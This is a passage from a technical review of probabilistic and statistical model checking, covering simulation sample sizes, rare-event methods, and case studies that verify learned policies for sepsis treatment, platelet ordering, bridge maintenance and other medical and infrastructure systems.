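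A query with a time limit avoids the stopping problem but can still be slow. At ten steps a second, a one-hour limit requires 36,000 passes. For a chain with 100 million states and ten transitions from each, a computer that performs a billion multiplications a second would need about ten hours.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking simulates many runs and counts the failures. It has to store only the current state, so state explosion does not affect it. It can also run the real network inside a simulator, without a perception abstraction. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that simulation can easily beat exhaustive tools in competitions if approximate answers are acceptable.

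The number of runs follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Let p be the true failure probability and p̂ the fraction of n independent runs that fail. The probability that p̂ is too high by e or more is at most exp(−2ne²), and the same limit applies to its being too low. To keep the total risk of such an error below d, the analyst needs

2 · exp(−2ne²) ≤ d, which gives n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²).

An error of 0.001 with 95% confidence (e = 0.001, d = 0.05) requires about 1.84 million runs (n). This number does not depend on the size of the model. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

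*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to the outputs of a neural network. This requires 3,800,452 samples for an error of 0.001 with 99.9% confidence. A second method in the toolbox requires 12,510 samples, but it establishes only that the output stays within a region with probability of at least 0.999. Counting violations would support the same claim with about 6,900 samples, provided none of them is a violation.

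*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval, so it needs fewer runs. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues calculate 9,701 runs with Clopper–Pearson and 18,445 with Hoeffding. The Clopper–Pearson figure is for the worst case, in which half of the runs fail. If the failure probability is near 0.01, about 40,000 runs are enough for an error of 0.001. An analyst who doesn't know the approximate failure probability in advance can use some runs to estimate it and then calculate how many more to do, provided that the two stages share the allowed 5% risk.

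Many tools use less reliable statistics. Budde and colleagues surveyed the defaults of current tools and found that only two of the ten that let the user specify a precision used a method with a proven guarantee. A common mistake is to compute a new interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough, which favours runs of luck. Another is to use the textbook interval based on the normal distribution,

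p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

If no run fails, p̂ is 0 and the interval has zero width, which would mean that the system is certain never to fail. Intervals for averages have the same problem. In one example, the whole average comes from an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000. Most sets of 500 runs miss that outcome entirely, so the textbook 95% interval after 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

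Kwiatkowska and colleagues find that simulation works particularly well for Markov chains and limited time horizons. Without a time limit, the program has to detect when a run can no longer fail. This may require storing the states it has visited, which would remove simulation's memory advantage.

### Why rare failures need so many runs

An error of 0.001 is useless if the failure probability p is one in a million, so the analyst needs an error that is small relative to p. In n runs, the expected number of failures is np, and for rare failures the standard deviation of the count is about √(np). To be within 10% of p with 95% confidence, the analyst needs 1.96 · √(np) ≤ 0.1 · np, so np must be at least 384. The simulation therefore has to produce about 384 failures, which takes about 384 million runs when p is one in a million.

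| Failure probability | Runs needed | Time at one millisecond per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 38,000 | 38 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.8 million | 64 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 380 million | 4.4 days |
| 1 in a billion | 380 billion | 12 years |

These figures use the normal approximation, so they are suitable for planning but are not guarantees. A Clopper–Pearson interval requires about 10% more runs. The runs are independent, so 1,000 processors could finish the last row in under five days. But a detailed driving simulator may take ten seconds per run, and at that speed even the one-in-a-million estimate would take 120 years of processor time.

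### Making failures more common in the simulation

Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulation so that failures happen more often, then corrects for the change. Suppose a vehicle crashes if its network misses a sign in three successive frames, and each miss has an independent probability of 0.01. The crash probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the simulation uses a miss probability of 0.5, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each of these crashes was (0.5/0.01)³, or 125,000, times too likely, so it counts as 1/125,000 of a crash. The average is then 1/8 × 1/125,000, which equals the true probability of one in a million. Estimating this probability to within 10% takes about 2,700 runs instead of 380 million.

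The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the analyst overlooks a route to failure. Suppose the vehicle also crashes if the network detects the sign in all three frames but the brakes fail, and the brakes fail one time in a million. The true crash probability is then about two in a million. If the simulation uses a miss probability of 0.99, the network detects the sign in all three frames in only one run in a million, and the brakes fail in only one in a million of those runs. The simulation will almost certainly never include such a crash, so its estimate will be one in a million, half the true value, with a very small apparent error.

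*Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that importance sampling can be much worse than ordinary simulation. According to *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015), the error is hard to bound unless the changed model is known to be perfect, and finding the perfect change typically requires going through every transition, which simulation is meant to avoid. Importance sampling also needs the original probabilities to correct its estimate. A perception abstraction provides them, but when a real network runs in a simulator, the probability of each image may be unknown.

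### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Importance splitting divides the route to failure into stages without changing the system's probabilities. In the three-miss example, the analyst simulates many first frames and records the fraction with a miss. The analyst then starts a second batch of runs from those misses and a third from the runs with two misses, each time recording the fraction that miss again. The estimated failure probability is the product of the three fractions. Each is about 0.01, which is easy to estimate. About 114,000 short runs per stage, or 340,000 in all, are enough to estimate the failure probability to within 10%.

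This version is called Fixed Effort and uses a fixed number of runs per stage. Another version copies a run whenever it gets closer to failure. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) illustrates this with coin tosses, where the rare event is three heads. If the program makes seven copies after the first head, each later success counts as 1/7. If it then makes five copies of one of those seven after the second head, a success among the five counts as 1/35. The RESTART method also removes extra copies when they move away from failure again.

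Both versions need an importance function, which assigns each state a number indicating how close it is to failure. Good importance functions are hard to find. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* derives one automatically from the structure of a fault tree. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) also takes timer values into account, since a component about to finish its repair is less dangerous than one that has just broken. Efficiency also depends strongly on where the analyst places the boundaries between stages (*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, 2026).

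A poor importance function wastes simulation runs, and no importance function helps if the failure has no intermediate stages. A car drifting off the road passes through many stages, but when a network causes a crash by misreading a single unusual image, nothing earlier in the run shows that a crash was likely.

### Choices that nobody has fixed

A simulator has to pick an action at every step, so it can analyse an MDP only if it has a rule for choosing actions. Some tools pick actions at random with equal probability. In the earlier example with actions A and B, this gives a failure probability of 0.017, between the minimum of 0.014 and the maximum of 0.020. The result can be much further from the maximum. Suppose the environment makes 20 yes-or-no choices and the system fails only if all 20 are "yes". The maximum failure probability is 1, but random choices produce a failure in only about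 one run in a million.

An alternative is to sample whole policies, simulate each one and report the worst. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) does this for several objectives at once. Sampling can find a dangerous policy but cannot prove that none exists. In the example with 20 choices, only about one policy in a million always chooses "yes", so a sample of 1,000 policies would almost certainly miss it. Exhaustive computation finds it quickly because it works backwards from the failure and takes the worst action at each step.

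### Choosing a method

| Model | Horizon | Failure probability | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 million states | Limited | Any | Step-bounded computation | Time grows with the number of steps |
| Up to about 100 million states | Unlimited | Any | Interval or optimistic value iteration | Slow if the system retries for a long time |
| More states, but very regular | Either | Any | Decision diagrams | Hard to predict whether they will fit in memory |
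| A few continuous variables | Limited | Moderate | Cells with upper bounds | Bounds may be loose |
| Very large, with unfixed choices | Either | Moderate | Abstraction or composition | Gives bounds that may be loose |
| Very large, with all choices fixed | Limited | Above about 1 in 10,000 | Ordinary simulation | Many runs for a precise answer |
| Very large, with all choices fixed | Limited | Lower, and failures build up gradually | Importance splitting | Needs a good importance function |
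| Very large, with all choices fixed and known probabilities | Limited | Lower, and every route to failure is known | Importance sampling | Can badly understate the risk |

The boundary of one in 10,000 is based on a run time of about a millisecond. With a slow simulator, ordinary simulation may be practical only for failures that occur in at least one run in 100.

The precision of the data also limits how precise the computation needs to be. Given the limited number of test images, TaxiNet's two-step failure probability could be anywhere between about 0.007 and 0.014. About 40,000 simulated runs would estimate the model's failure probability to within 0.001, which is already much more precise than the data. An exhaustive computation is faster for such a small model, but its extra precision doesn't improve the estimate for the actual aircraft.

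## Reported uses in medicine

The first medical studies to use probabilistic model checking analysed devices with no learned component. Recent studies analyse trained policies and predictions, and some estimate probabilities from patient records. Three of these, on sepsis, platelet stocks and cardiac arrest, date from 2025 and 2026. None of the three reports a regulatory submission or any effect on a patient's treatment.

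### Pacemakers and insulin pumps

A pacemaker sends electrical impulses to the heart when its natural rhythm is too slow. Chen, Diciolla and colleagues analysed a basic two-lead pacemaker in *Quantitative Verification of Implantable Cardiac Pacemakers* (2012). Their model of the device was a set of timing rules that other researchers had written by hand from a manufacturer's descriptions. Only the heart model used data. It combined equations fitted to real recordings with a Markov chain that switches between normal and abnormal beats. An analyst can estimate the chain's probabilities from an individual patient's data.

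The researchers divided time into steps of 2 milliseconds, so five minutes of heartbeats required 150,000 states. They checked whether the pacemaker corrects a slow heartbeat without causing a fast one, and also examined sensor noise and energy use. A follow-up, *Quantitative verification of implantable cardiac pacemakers over hybrid heart models* (2014), let users supply their own models of the heart and the device. *Closed-loop quantitative verification of rate-adaptive pacemakers*, by Paoletti, Patanè and Kwiatkowska, examined devices that adjust the heart rate to the patient's activity and have settings that depend on many individual factors.

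The safety of insulin pumps depends on the people who use them. Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012), in *Simulating Insulin Infusion Pump Risks by In-Silico Modeling*, used simulation and statistical model checking to study the risks of using the pumps. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *A Data-Driven Behavior Modeling and Analysis Framework for Diabetic Patients*, learned the users' behaviour from data. The pumps in their study had no learned component. They recommended a dose at each meal, which the user had to approve or change.

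The data came from 55 patients, with about a month of records each. A clustering algorithm found three patterns of eating and four patterns of trust in the recommended dose. Some patients nearly always followed it, while others usually took more. The researchers combined these patterns with a model of glucose regulation fitted to each patient, and used PRISM to compare the outcomes. In the simulations, switching to a different behaviour pattern could significantly improve a patient's glucose control. This was a computer experiment, so it could not show whether real patients would benefit.

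### A sepsis model built from hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with a series of decisions, including how much fluid to give into a vein and how much of the drugs called vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built an MDP of these decisions from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients treated between 2001 and 2012. They intended it as a benchmark for reinforcement learning algorithms. They built it in four steps:

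1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and describe each block by 47 features, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. Group similar blocks automatically. Each group becomes a state.
3. Divide the doses of fluid and of vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities for each state and action from how often each next state followed in the records.

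The benchmark has 716 states, three of which represent survival, death and the end of the run. A patient counts as a survivor if still alive after 90 days. Gross added a starting state that reproduces the mix of patients at admission, bringing the total to 717, and analysed the model with COOL-MC. The policy was a neural network with four layers of 512 neurons that took as input the average values of 47 features for the current state.

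Gross first used Storm to find the best and worst results that any policy could achieve in the model, then computed the trained network's results. The label "high_sofa" marks the quarter of states with the highest SOFA scores, a standard measure of organ failure.

| Policies | Query | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Pmax=? [ F survived ] | Best achievable survival | 0.8751 |
| All | Pmin=? [ F survived ] | Worst possible survival | 0.633 |
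| All | Pmax=? [ ¬high_sofa U survived ] | Most survival without severe organ failure | 0.4667 |
| All | Pmin=? [ F high_sofa ] | Least severe organ failure | 0.4428 |
| All | Pmin=? [ ¬high_sofa U died ] | Fewest deaths without severe organ failure | 0.0504 |
| Trained | P=? [ F survived ] | Survival | 0.8751 |
| Trained | P=? [ untreated U survived ] | Survival without either treatment | 0.2159 |
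| Trained | P=? [ F max_fluid_only ] | Maximum fluid and no vasopressors at some point | 0.5414 |
| Trained | P=? [ F max_both ] | Maximum doses of both at some point | 0.1029 |

Each result for all policies may come from a different policy, so a hospital might not be able to achieve them together. At best, 55.7% of patients avoid severe organ failure, and at most 46.7% survive without it. If every stay ends in survival or death, at least 9% of patients under a policy that achieved the 55.7% figure would die without ever reaching a high SOFA score, well above the minimum of 5%. The figure of 0.4428 also includes patients who arrive with severe organ failure, so it does not measure how many deteriorate in hospital.

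The trained policy's death probability is 0.1249, the lowest possible in the model. Gross first trained the network to copy the optimal policy that Storm had computed. The network then continued learning over 25,000 simulated stays under a shield, a program that checks each action and replaces any it does not allow. Here the shield replaced every action that was not optimal for survival with one that was. The result therefore confirms that the network learned the optimal actions well, but it is not evidence that reinforcement learning would have found them on its own.

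The shield also did not enforce any separate medical rule. Choudhary and colleagues warn that sudden changes in vasopressor dose can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and that a policy based only on the patient's current state may make many such changes.

### Why the policy depended on earlier doses

Gross used two methods to find out which of the 47 features affected the network's decisions. The first, feature pruning, disconnects one feature from the network, rebuilds the induced chain and recomputes the survival probability. Disconnecting the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours reduced that probability the most. The second method shuffles one feature's values among the states and measures how often the chosen action changes. By this measure, the same feature was the most important in 93.4% of states.

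Gross concludes that the network may have learned a simple rule, such as continuing or adjusting the last dose, instead of responding to the patient's condition. The rule works perfectly in the benchmark because previous doses and the patient's condition are closely linked there, but it could fail in a hospital where doctors dose differently. Gross could not have found this problem from the survival probability alone, which was already the best possible.

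The evidence for a habit is suggestive but not conclusive. A network can use other features besides the most important one. The benchmark also contains only about 700 fixed combinations of feature values, so the network only has to distinguish between them, and the previous dose may be a convenient way to do so. Gross also labelled the states in which this feature was the most important and found that the probability of reaching one was 1.0, but this adds little because almost every state has the label.

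A direct test would be to change the previous dose while keeping the patient's other measurements the same, and have doctors judge whether the new action makes sense.

### What "exact" means for the sepsis results

Gross contrasts the exact probabilities from model checking with the statistical estimates that earlier researchers used to evaluate sepsis policies. Model checking is exact for the benchmark, apart from numerical error, but the benchmark's own probabilities are statistical estimates.

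The data cover 17,000 patients but include few observations for each combination of patient state and action. The average stay has 13.27 blocks, which gives about 226,000 blocks in total. Spread evenly over about 713 states and 25 actions, that would be fewer than 13 observations per combination. Choudhary and colleagues therefore kept only the actions that doctors had taken more than 20 times in a given state. An earlier version of the model, by other researchers, used a threshold of five.

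| Result in the model | Threshold of 5 | Threshold of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival under the doctors' estimated policy | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Survival under random actions | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Best achievable survival | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Average stay under the best policy, in blocks | 24.8 | 11.0 |

Raising the threshold triples the lowest achievable death probability, from 4% to 12%. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that with the lower threshold, the optimal policy selects rare actions that happened to go well. Suppose ten treatments each have a true 20% risk of death. If doctors tried each on six patients, there would be a 95% chance that at least one treatment had no deaths, and an optimiser would choose it as if it had no risk. With 21 patients each, the chance falls to 9%. The higher threshold reduces this bias but does not remove it, so even the estimate of 0.8751 is probably too high. Nobody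 checked that estimate against records that were not used to build the model.

Doctors gave more treatment to patients who looked sicker, and a state that merges many patients may not record this difference. Collecting more records would not solve this problem. The following numbers are invented.

| Patients in the same state | Share of patients | Share given the drug | Risk of death with the drug | Risk of death without it |
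|---|---|---|---|---|
| More ill | 50% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Less ill | 50% | 20% | 7.5% | 10% |

The drug reduces the risk by a quarter in both groups. But most of the patients who received it were more ill, so their death rate in the records is

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.255,

compared with 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16 for those who did not. A model built from these records would make the drug look harmful. The optimal policy would withhold it from everyone, and the model checker would compute a death probability of 0.16. The true probability under that policy would be 0.25, whereas giving the drug to everyone would reduce it to 0.19.

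The same mechanism could affect the sepsis policy, which gives neither treatment in 32.4% of states. Doctors may have left patients in those states untreated because the patients were already recovering. A randomised trial would avoid the problem. With hospital records, an analyst has to assume that the 47 features capture everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes, and that grouping the patients into states loses none of that information.

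The model also cannot measure the danger of unusual treatments, because the benchmark replaces any action that doctors rarely took in a state with a random choice among the common ones. A policy that ordered a dangerous overdose would therefore have the same death probability as ordinary care. For the same reason, 0.633 is the worst result only among common treatments, and a policy could do more harm to patients than that. The replacement also helps to explain why random actions do as well as the doctors' estimated policy, at 0.78 each. Because the model gives them the same result, it is a weak basis for ranking treatments.

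Another check compares the model with the records it was built from. Under the doctors' estimated policy, the model's survival rate is close to the recorded 0.77, but the average simulated stay lasts 9.2 blocks instead of 13.3. The model therefore does not accurately reproduce the course of the illness, which matters for PCTL queries about events during the stay, such as how often patients reach a high SOFA score.

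Gross acknowledges that grouping patients loses clinical detail and that the records reflect old treatment practices. The study's stated purpose is to show how clinicians could investigate and debug a policy before deployment, and both Gross and the benchmark's creators warn against using the results to guide treatment. The method suits this purpose much better than it suits estimating mortality. For example, a clinician could list every state in which the policy withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. That list depends on the policy and the feature values, not on the doubtful transition probabilities. A policy that performs badly in the model should be examined, but performing well is not enough reason to trust it.

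### Ordering platelets

Hospitals give platelets to patients with conditions such as cancer and severe bleeding, but platelets last only about five days. If a blood bank orders too few, patients may go without, and if it orders too many, some platelets expire. In *Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Platelet Inventory Management*, Gross (2026) trained a neural network to choose the orders and analysed it with COOL-MC.

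Only the ordering policy was learned. Gross wrote the rest of the model by hand, adapting an earlier study of a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Demand varies randomly around an average for each day of the week and totals about 144 platelet pools a week. One unit in the model represents four pools, and the store holds at most 30 units. The state records the day, the pending order and how many units have each remaining shelf life. The full MDP has about 1.7 million states, but the Markov chain induced by the network's policy has only 5,209 for the analysis of running out of stock.

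Each day takes two steps, one for ordering and one for demand, so the horizon of 200 steps is 100 days. Within that time, the stock has a 2.9% probability of falling to zero, and the store has a 1.1% probability of becoming full. If the risk of running out stays constant, 2.9% in 100 days is about 10% a year.

Gross reports that the optimal policy from the full MDP has a probability of about 3 in 10 billion of running out and zero of filling the store. The network is about 90 million times more likely to run out. However, its training minimised a combined cost of shortages and expired units, not just the probability of running out. A policy designed only to avoid an empty store might let many more platelets expire.

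Both queries only approximate what a blood bank needs to know. The study uses a full store as a stand-in for wastage, but units can expire every week in a store that is never full. The query for an empty store can also miss shortages, because the model adds the pending order in the same step that it subtracts the day's demand. If patients need ten units when the store has seven and an order of eight is pending, three units of demand go unmet, but the step ends with eight units in stock. The probability of a shortage could therefore be well above 2.9%. Gross's model already computes the expected shortage and the expected number of expired units for its training penalties, so queries based on those would be more informative.

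The behavioural analysis is still useful. Removing the network's input for the count of the freshest units raised the probability of an empty store more than tenfold, to about 33%, which shows that the policy depends on accurate records of new stock. In about half of the runs that ended with an empty store, stock had never fallen below five units beforehand, so an alarm set to go off below five would have given no warning.

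Gross also replaced every order of 14 units with an order of six, and the probability of running out hardly changed. The network had chosen 14 units in 11.8% of the chain's states, and Gross infers that stocks were ample in those states. Another possible reason is that the system rarely enters them.

Gross suggests managers could run such checks before adopting an ordering policy. The demand figures come from a single region, so a blood bank elsewhere would first have to replace them with its own.

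### Predictions for survivors of cardiac arrest

A learned component can also supply the model's probabilities instead of choosing actions. In *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, Maaz and Chan (2025) analysed a model of what happens to patients after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. They trained a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no rules, on data from 22,017 Canadian cases. The tree uses characteristics such as age, sex and the time until defibrillation to predict a patient's death or level of disability on leaving hospital. A Markov chain with 20 states then models the patient's progress from year to year, using probabilities from the medical literature.

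Maaz and Chan treat the patient's characteristics as unknowns and search for the combination that gives the highest or lowest result in a whole group, such as all women over 65, whereas ordinary model checking would analyse one patient at a time. They first compute the range of each prediction over the group, use these ranges to limit the possible values in the chain, and then pass the narrowed problem to an optimisation program. For decision trees with eight levels, this took 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 11 minutes without the narrowing. Neural networks were much harder, and the method often ran out of time on networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons.

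The method can bound the probability of reaching a failure state, but the cardiac arrest study used it to compute net monetary benefit, a measure used to decide whether a treatment is worth its cost. The highest value for men was about 50% above the highest for women, which the researchers attribute to lower predicted mortality among men. These values are the best case in each group, not the average, and may come from combinations of characteristics that no real patient has. A worst-case failure probability could also come from such a combination, but it would then overstate the risk to real patients, if the tree's predictions are accurate.

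## Reported uses in infrastructure and industry

Operators of railways, communications networks and factories keep long records of failures and repairs, so analysts can compare a model's predictions with what happened. In the studies below, the systems with such records have no learned component. Studies of learned policies for bridge maintenance and electricity grids rely on simulation or invented probabilities. Some robots have used probabilistic model checking in the field to plan their actions, but not to certify a failure rate.

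### From failure and repair times to a Markov chain

For conventional equipment, an analyst usually starts with each component's average time to failure and average repair time. The failure and repair rates are 1 divided by these averages. A continuous-time Markov chain combines these rates. If a component works for m hours on average before it fails, and its age doesn't affect its chance of failing, the probability that it fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/m).

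Calder and Sevegnani (2015), in *Stochastic event based model checking for predicting component failures and service availability*, built such a chain for a communications network that had been in service for several years. Each site has a main and a backup channel for transmitting, and another pair for receiving. A year of fault tickets from one sector gave averages of 452 hours between failures and 18 hours per repair.

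A simplified pair of channels shows how the calculation works. Suppose each channel fails every 452 hours on average and a crew repairs one channel at a time. Let π₀, π₁ and π₂ be the long-run shares of time with no, one and two channels out. Over a long period, the chain must move up from each level as often as it moves back down:

(2/452) · π₀ = (1/18) · π₁

(1/452) · π₁ = (1/18) · π₂

The shares add up to 1, so π₀ is 0.924, π₁ is 0.074 and π₂ is 0.0029. A single channel would be out 3.8% of the time, but both are out together only 0.29% of the time, or about 26 hours a year. This assumes that the channels fail independently, but Calder and Sevegnani found tickets in which the main and backup channels failed simultaneously, and acknowledged that these failures may need a different kind of model.

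The full model adds remote reboots, visits by engineers, power cuts and floods. Three sites serve the sector, and each has 73 possible states, so the chain has 73³, or 389,017, states. The table compares the model's long-run results with the sector's records.

| Status of the sector | Model | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Fully serviceable | 88.46% | 86.54% |
| Working with reduced redundancy | 11.53% | 13.56% |
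| No service | 10⁻⁸% | 0.00% |

The first two rows agree well, but the comparison appears to use the same tickets that supplied the rates, so it tests consistency, not prediction. The last row, about three milliseconds a year, is impossible to check. The calculation treats the sites as independent, with each down for roughly four hours a year and all three outages overlapping only by chance. A single cause that disabled all three sites for one hour per century would add more than 10,000 times as much downtime, and would probably not appear in a year of records.

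Rare events also made the rates hard to estimate. No site failed completely during the year, so the researchers searched older records and estimated one failure every 11.33 years. If that rate comes from a single failure, its 95% interval runs from about one failure every two years to one every 450 years.

The model is more useful for deciding what to repair first. Suppose all three sites have lost some redundancy and the operator accepts at most a 0.4% probability of losing service. With an average repair time of 20 hours, the probability passes this limit after 20 hours. Cutting the average repair time to 15 hours delays this to 34 hours, and fully restoring one site keeps the probability below the limit for the whole 48 hours studied. Counting how many more faults the sector can tolerate would be a poor guide to repair priorities. In one example, a sector two events away from losing service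 was about 15 times less likely to lose it within 48 hours than a sector four events away.

### Wear and inspection on the railway

The formula 1 − e^(−t/m) cannot represent wear, so in *Reliability-centered Maintenance of the Electrically Insulated Railway Joint via Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters, Guck and colleagues divided a component's life into phases. They worked with ProRail, the Dutch railway network manager, on the insulated joints that electrically separate sections of track so that the signalling system can detect trains.

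A part that lasts ten years on average has a 9.5% chance of failing in its first year if its wear is modelled as a single phase. With four phases averaging 2.5 years each, the chance is 0.08%, because the part has to pass through all four before it fails. If an inspection finds that a part has reached a certain phase, a repair returns it to an earlier one. The researchers added these phases, inspections and repairs to a fault tree, along with links through which one fault speeds up wear in other parts.

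Their estimates came from 40,000 simulated runs per result. The table gives yearly failures among 50,000 joints for the main causes.

| Cause | Predicted | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Poor track geometry | 110 | 48 |
| Broken fishplate (a plate that joins the rails) | 129 | 83 |
| Rail head broken out | 68 | 30 |
| Broken glue connection | 70 | 37 |
| Metal overhang bypassing the joint | 212 | 200 |
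| Short circuit from shavings | 156 | 150 |
| Short circuit from splinters | 254 | 261 |
| Short circuit from a foreign object | 199 | 200 |
| All 14 causes | 1,252 | 1,057 |

For the four electrical causes, the predicted and recorded totals differ by about 1%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ruijters and colleagues had adjusted some of the model's parameters until its predictions matched the same failure records. The initial values of those parameters came from questionnaires to maintenance experts. For the four mechanical causes, the model predicts nearly twice as many failures as ProRail recorded. The researchers suspect that crews often repair these faults before they reach the official threshold, and that engineers report the immediate defect instead of the poor geometry that caused it.

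Mechanical failures could derail a train, whereas electrical failures mostly cause delays because the detection system is designed to fail safely. The model fits electrical failures better, even though mechanical failures matter more for safety, but its error on mechanical failures is on the cautious side.

In the model used to answer ProRail's question about maintenance, four inspections a year were close to the cheapest policy, and total cost differed little between two and six. Repairing parts at a threshold one-third lower would roughly halve the failures and raise total cost by 16%.

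### Industrial software and what carries over to a network

Software does not wear out, so it needs another source of failure probabilities. Koziolek, Schlich and Bilich (2010), in *A Large-Scale Industrial Case Study on Architecture-Based Software Reliability Analysis*, analysed a control system from the engineering company ABB, with more than 100 components in nine subsystems and over three million lines of code. In a model of this type, each state is the subsystem currently running. If subsystem i fails with probability fᵢ when it runs, and otherwise passes control to subsystem j with probability P(i, j), the probability of an eventual failure is

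x(i) = fᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) · Σ P(i, j) · x(j).

The researchers estimated the transition probabilities from logs. SDQ-Wiki's *Reliability Prediction Case Study* describes a later model of the system with eight subsystems. Its failure probabilities came from bug reports, and its transition probabilities from two days of logs covering two typical uses. ABB kept the system's reliability confidential, but varying the mix of tasks within the range of typical customers changed it by up to 0.2%. At least one of those mixes must therefore have a failure probability of about 0.2% or more.

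A neural network is more like this software than like a rail joint. It does not wear out, and its errors depend on its inputs, so a failure rate measured at one site may be wrong for another. The structure of the conventional models still applies, because the cameras, computers and brakes around the network break and need repair, and a Markov chain can combine their failure rates with the network's error probabilities.

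Redundancy carries over less well, because two copies of the same network make the same mistake on the same image.

Repair also differs between conventional controllers and neural networks. PRISM's *Embedded Control System* is a textbook-style example of a controller whose input and output processors each suffer a temporary fault about once a day and reboot in 30 seconds. The main processor shuts the system down if it has to skip too many cycles in a row. Raising the limit from one skipped cycle to seven lengthens the average working time before a shutdown from 14.3 to 19.9 days, because a reboot usually clears the fault first. Rebooting would not correct a network that misreads a sign in low sun. Retraining might, but the old failure records would then no longer apply. ProRail, by contrast, could pool records from 50,000 joints because their design stayed much the same.

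*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, reports that IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard, does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems, which bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. Engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have verified selected properties of a neural network that regulates a cooling tower, including whether any input could make the network choose a fan speed in a given range. This check gives a yes-or-no answer rather than a failure probability.

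### A learned maintenance policy for three bridges

In *Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Multi-bridge Network Maintenance*, Gross (2026) used COOL-MC to compute the failure probability of a learned maintenance policy. Three bridges share a budget of 10 units, which renews every four years. Each year, the policy, a neural network, selects one action for each bridge from doing nothing (free), minor maintenance (1 unit), major maintenance (2 units) and replacement (4 units). The state consists of each bridge's condition on the American inspection scale, from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), the remaining budget and the year.

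The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The chain induced by the trained network has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions for the failure query, which took 51 seconds. All bridges start in good condition or better, and the horizon is 20 years.

| Event within 20 years | Probability under the trained policy |
|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 0.0355 |
| A bridge reaches critical condition | 0.1191 |
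| A bridge reaches poor condition | 0.3616 |
| The budget reaches exactly zero | 0.0000012 |

The lowest achievable probability of each event is zero because the model assumes that an unmaintained bridge drops at most one condition level a year, so a manager who acts early always has time to prevent the event. The model therefore rules out a sudden collapse from good condition, although Gross cites the 2024 collapse of the Carola Bridge in Dresden as a reminder that failure can come without warning.

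The probabilities are synthetic. Those for the middle of the scale come from an earlier study's figures for stay cables, and Gross constructed the rest. Gross advises caution with the absolute results, so 3.55% is not an estimate for any real bridge. The model also assumes that inspection ratings are exact, although inspectors' ratings of the same component can differ by several points.

The figures for the policy's behaviour deserve more attention because they could reveal faults in the network. To test whether the policy neglects maintenance towards the end of the 20 years, Gross altered its input to always indicate the last four years. The failure probability rose to 7.5%. Training had rewarded the network for keeping bridges standing until year 20 and for saving money, but not for leaving them in good condition. A query for the probability that a bridge is in poor condition at year 20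 would measure this effect, which the 3.55% figure does not include.

The network also responded unevenly to the three bridges. When bridge 3 was the only one in bad condition, its rating ranked sixth among the seven inputs by influence on the network's output. Gross suggests retraining with a design that treats the bridges alike.

Gross takes the tiny probability of an empty budget as a sign of cautious spending, but the way the model handles unaffordable actions could also explain it. The network's most common choice costs 4 units. After two years of it, 2 units remain, which is too few for a third. If the network still selects that action, the model substitutes the first affordable one on its list, which is to do nothing. The budget then never reaches zero, yet the bridges get no maintenance. The query should instead measure how often the network selects an action it cannot afford.

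With three bridges, Storm can find the best policy without a neural network. Learning becomes attractive for larger groups, since four options for each of 20 bridges make about a trillion joint actions. At that size, the lowest achievable failure probability may be unknown, and even the Markov chain induced by a learned policy may be too large to build.

### Learned control of electricity grids

Grid controllers face a similar number of combinations because they can change how lines connect at many substations. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) gives this as one reason safety methods with theoretical guarantees are hard to apply to grids. The paper combines a learned controller with a run-time shield, and notes that learned controllers often fail in rare emergencies or on unfamiliar grids.

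Researchers usually evaluate these controllers in simulation, using measures other than failure probability. For example, *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control in Power Grids* (2026) reports the average reward, the average number of steps survived and the time per decision on simulated grids from a competition series. Controllers with the same average survival can have very different failure probabilities. Suppose one controller always fails after 90 of 100 steps, while another fails immediately in 10% of runs and completes the rest. Both survive 90 steps on average, but their failure probabilities are 100% and 10%. Researchers who already run such simulations could report the share of failed runs, with a confidence interval, from the same runs.

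### Robots that plan with model checking

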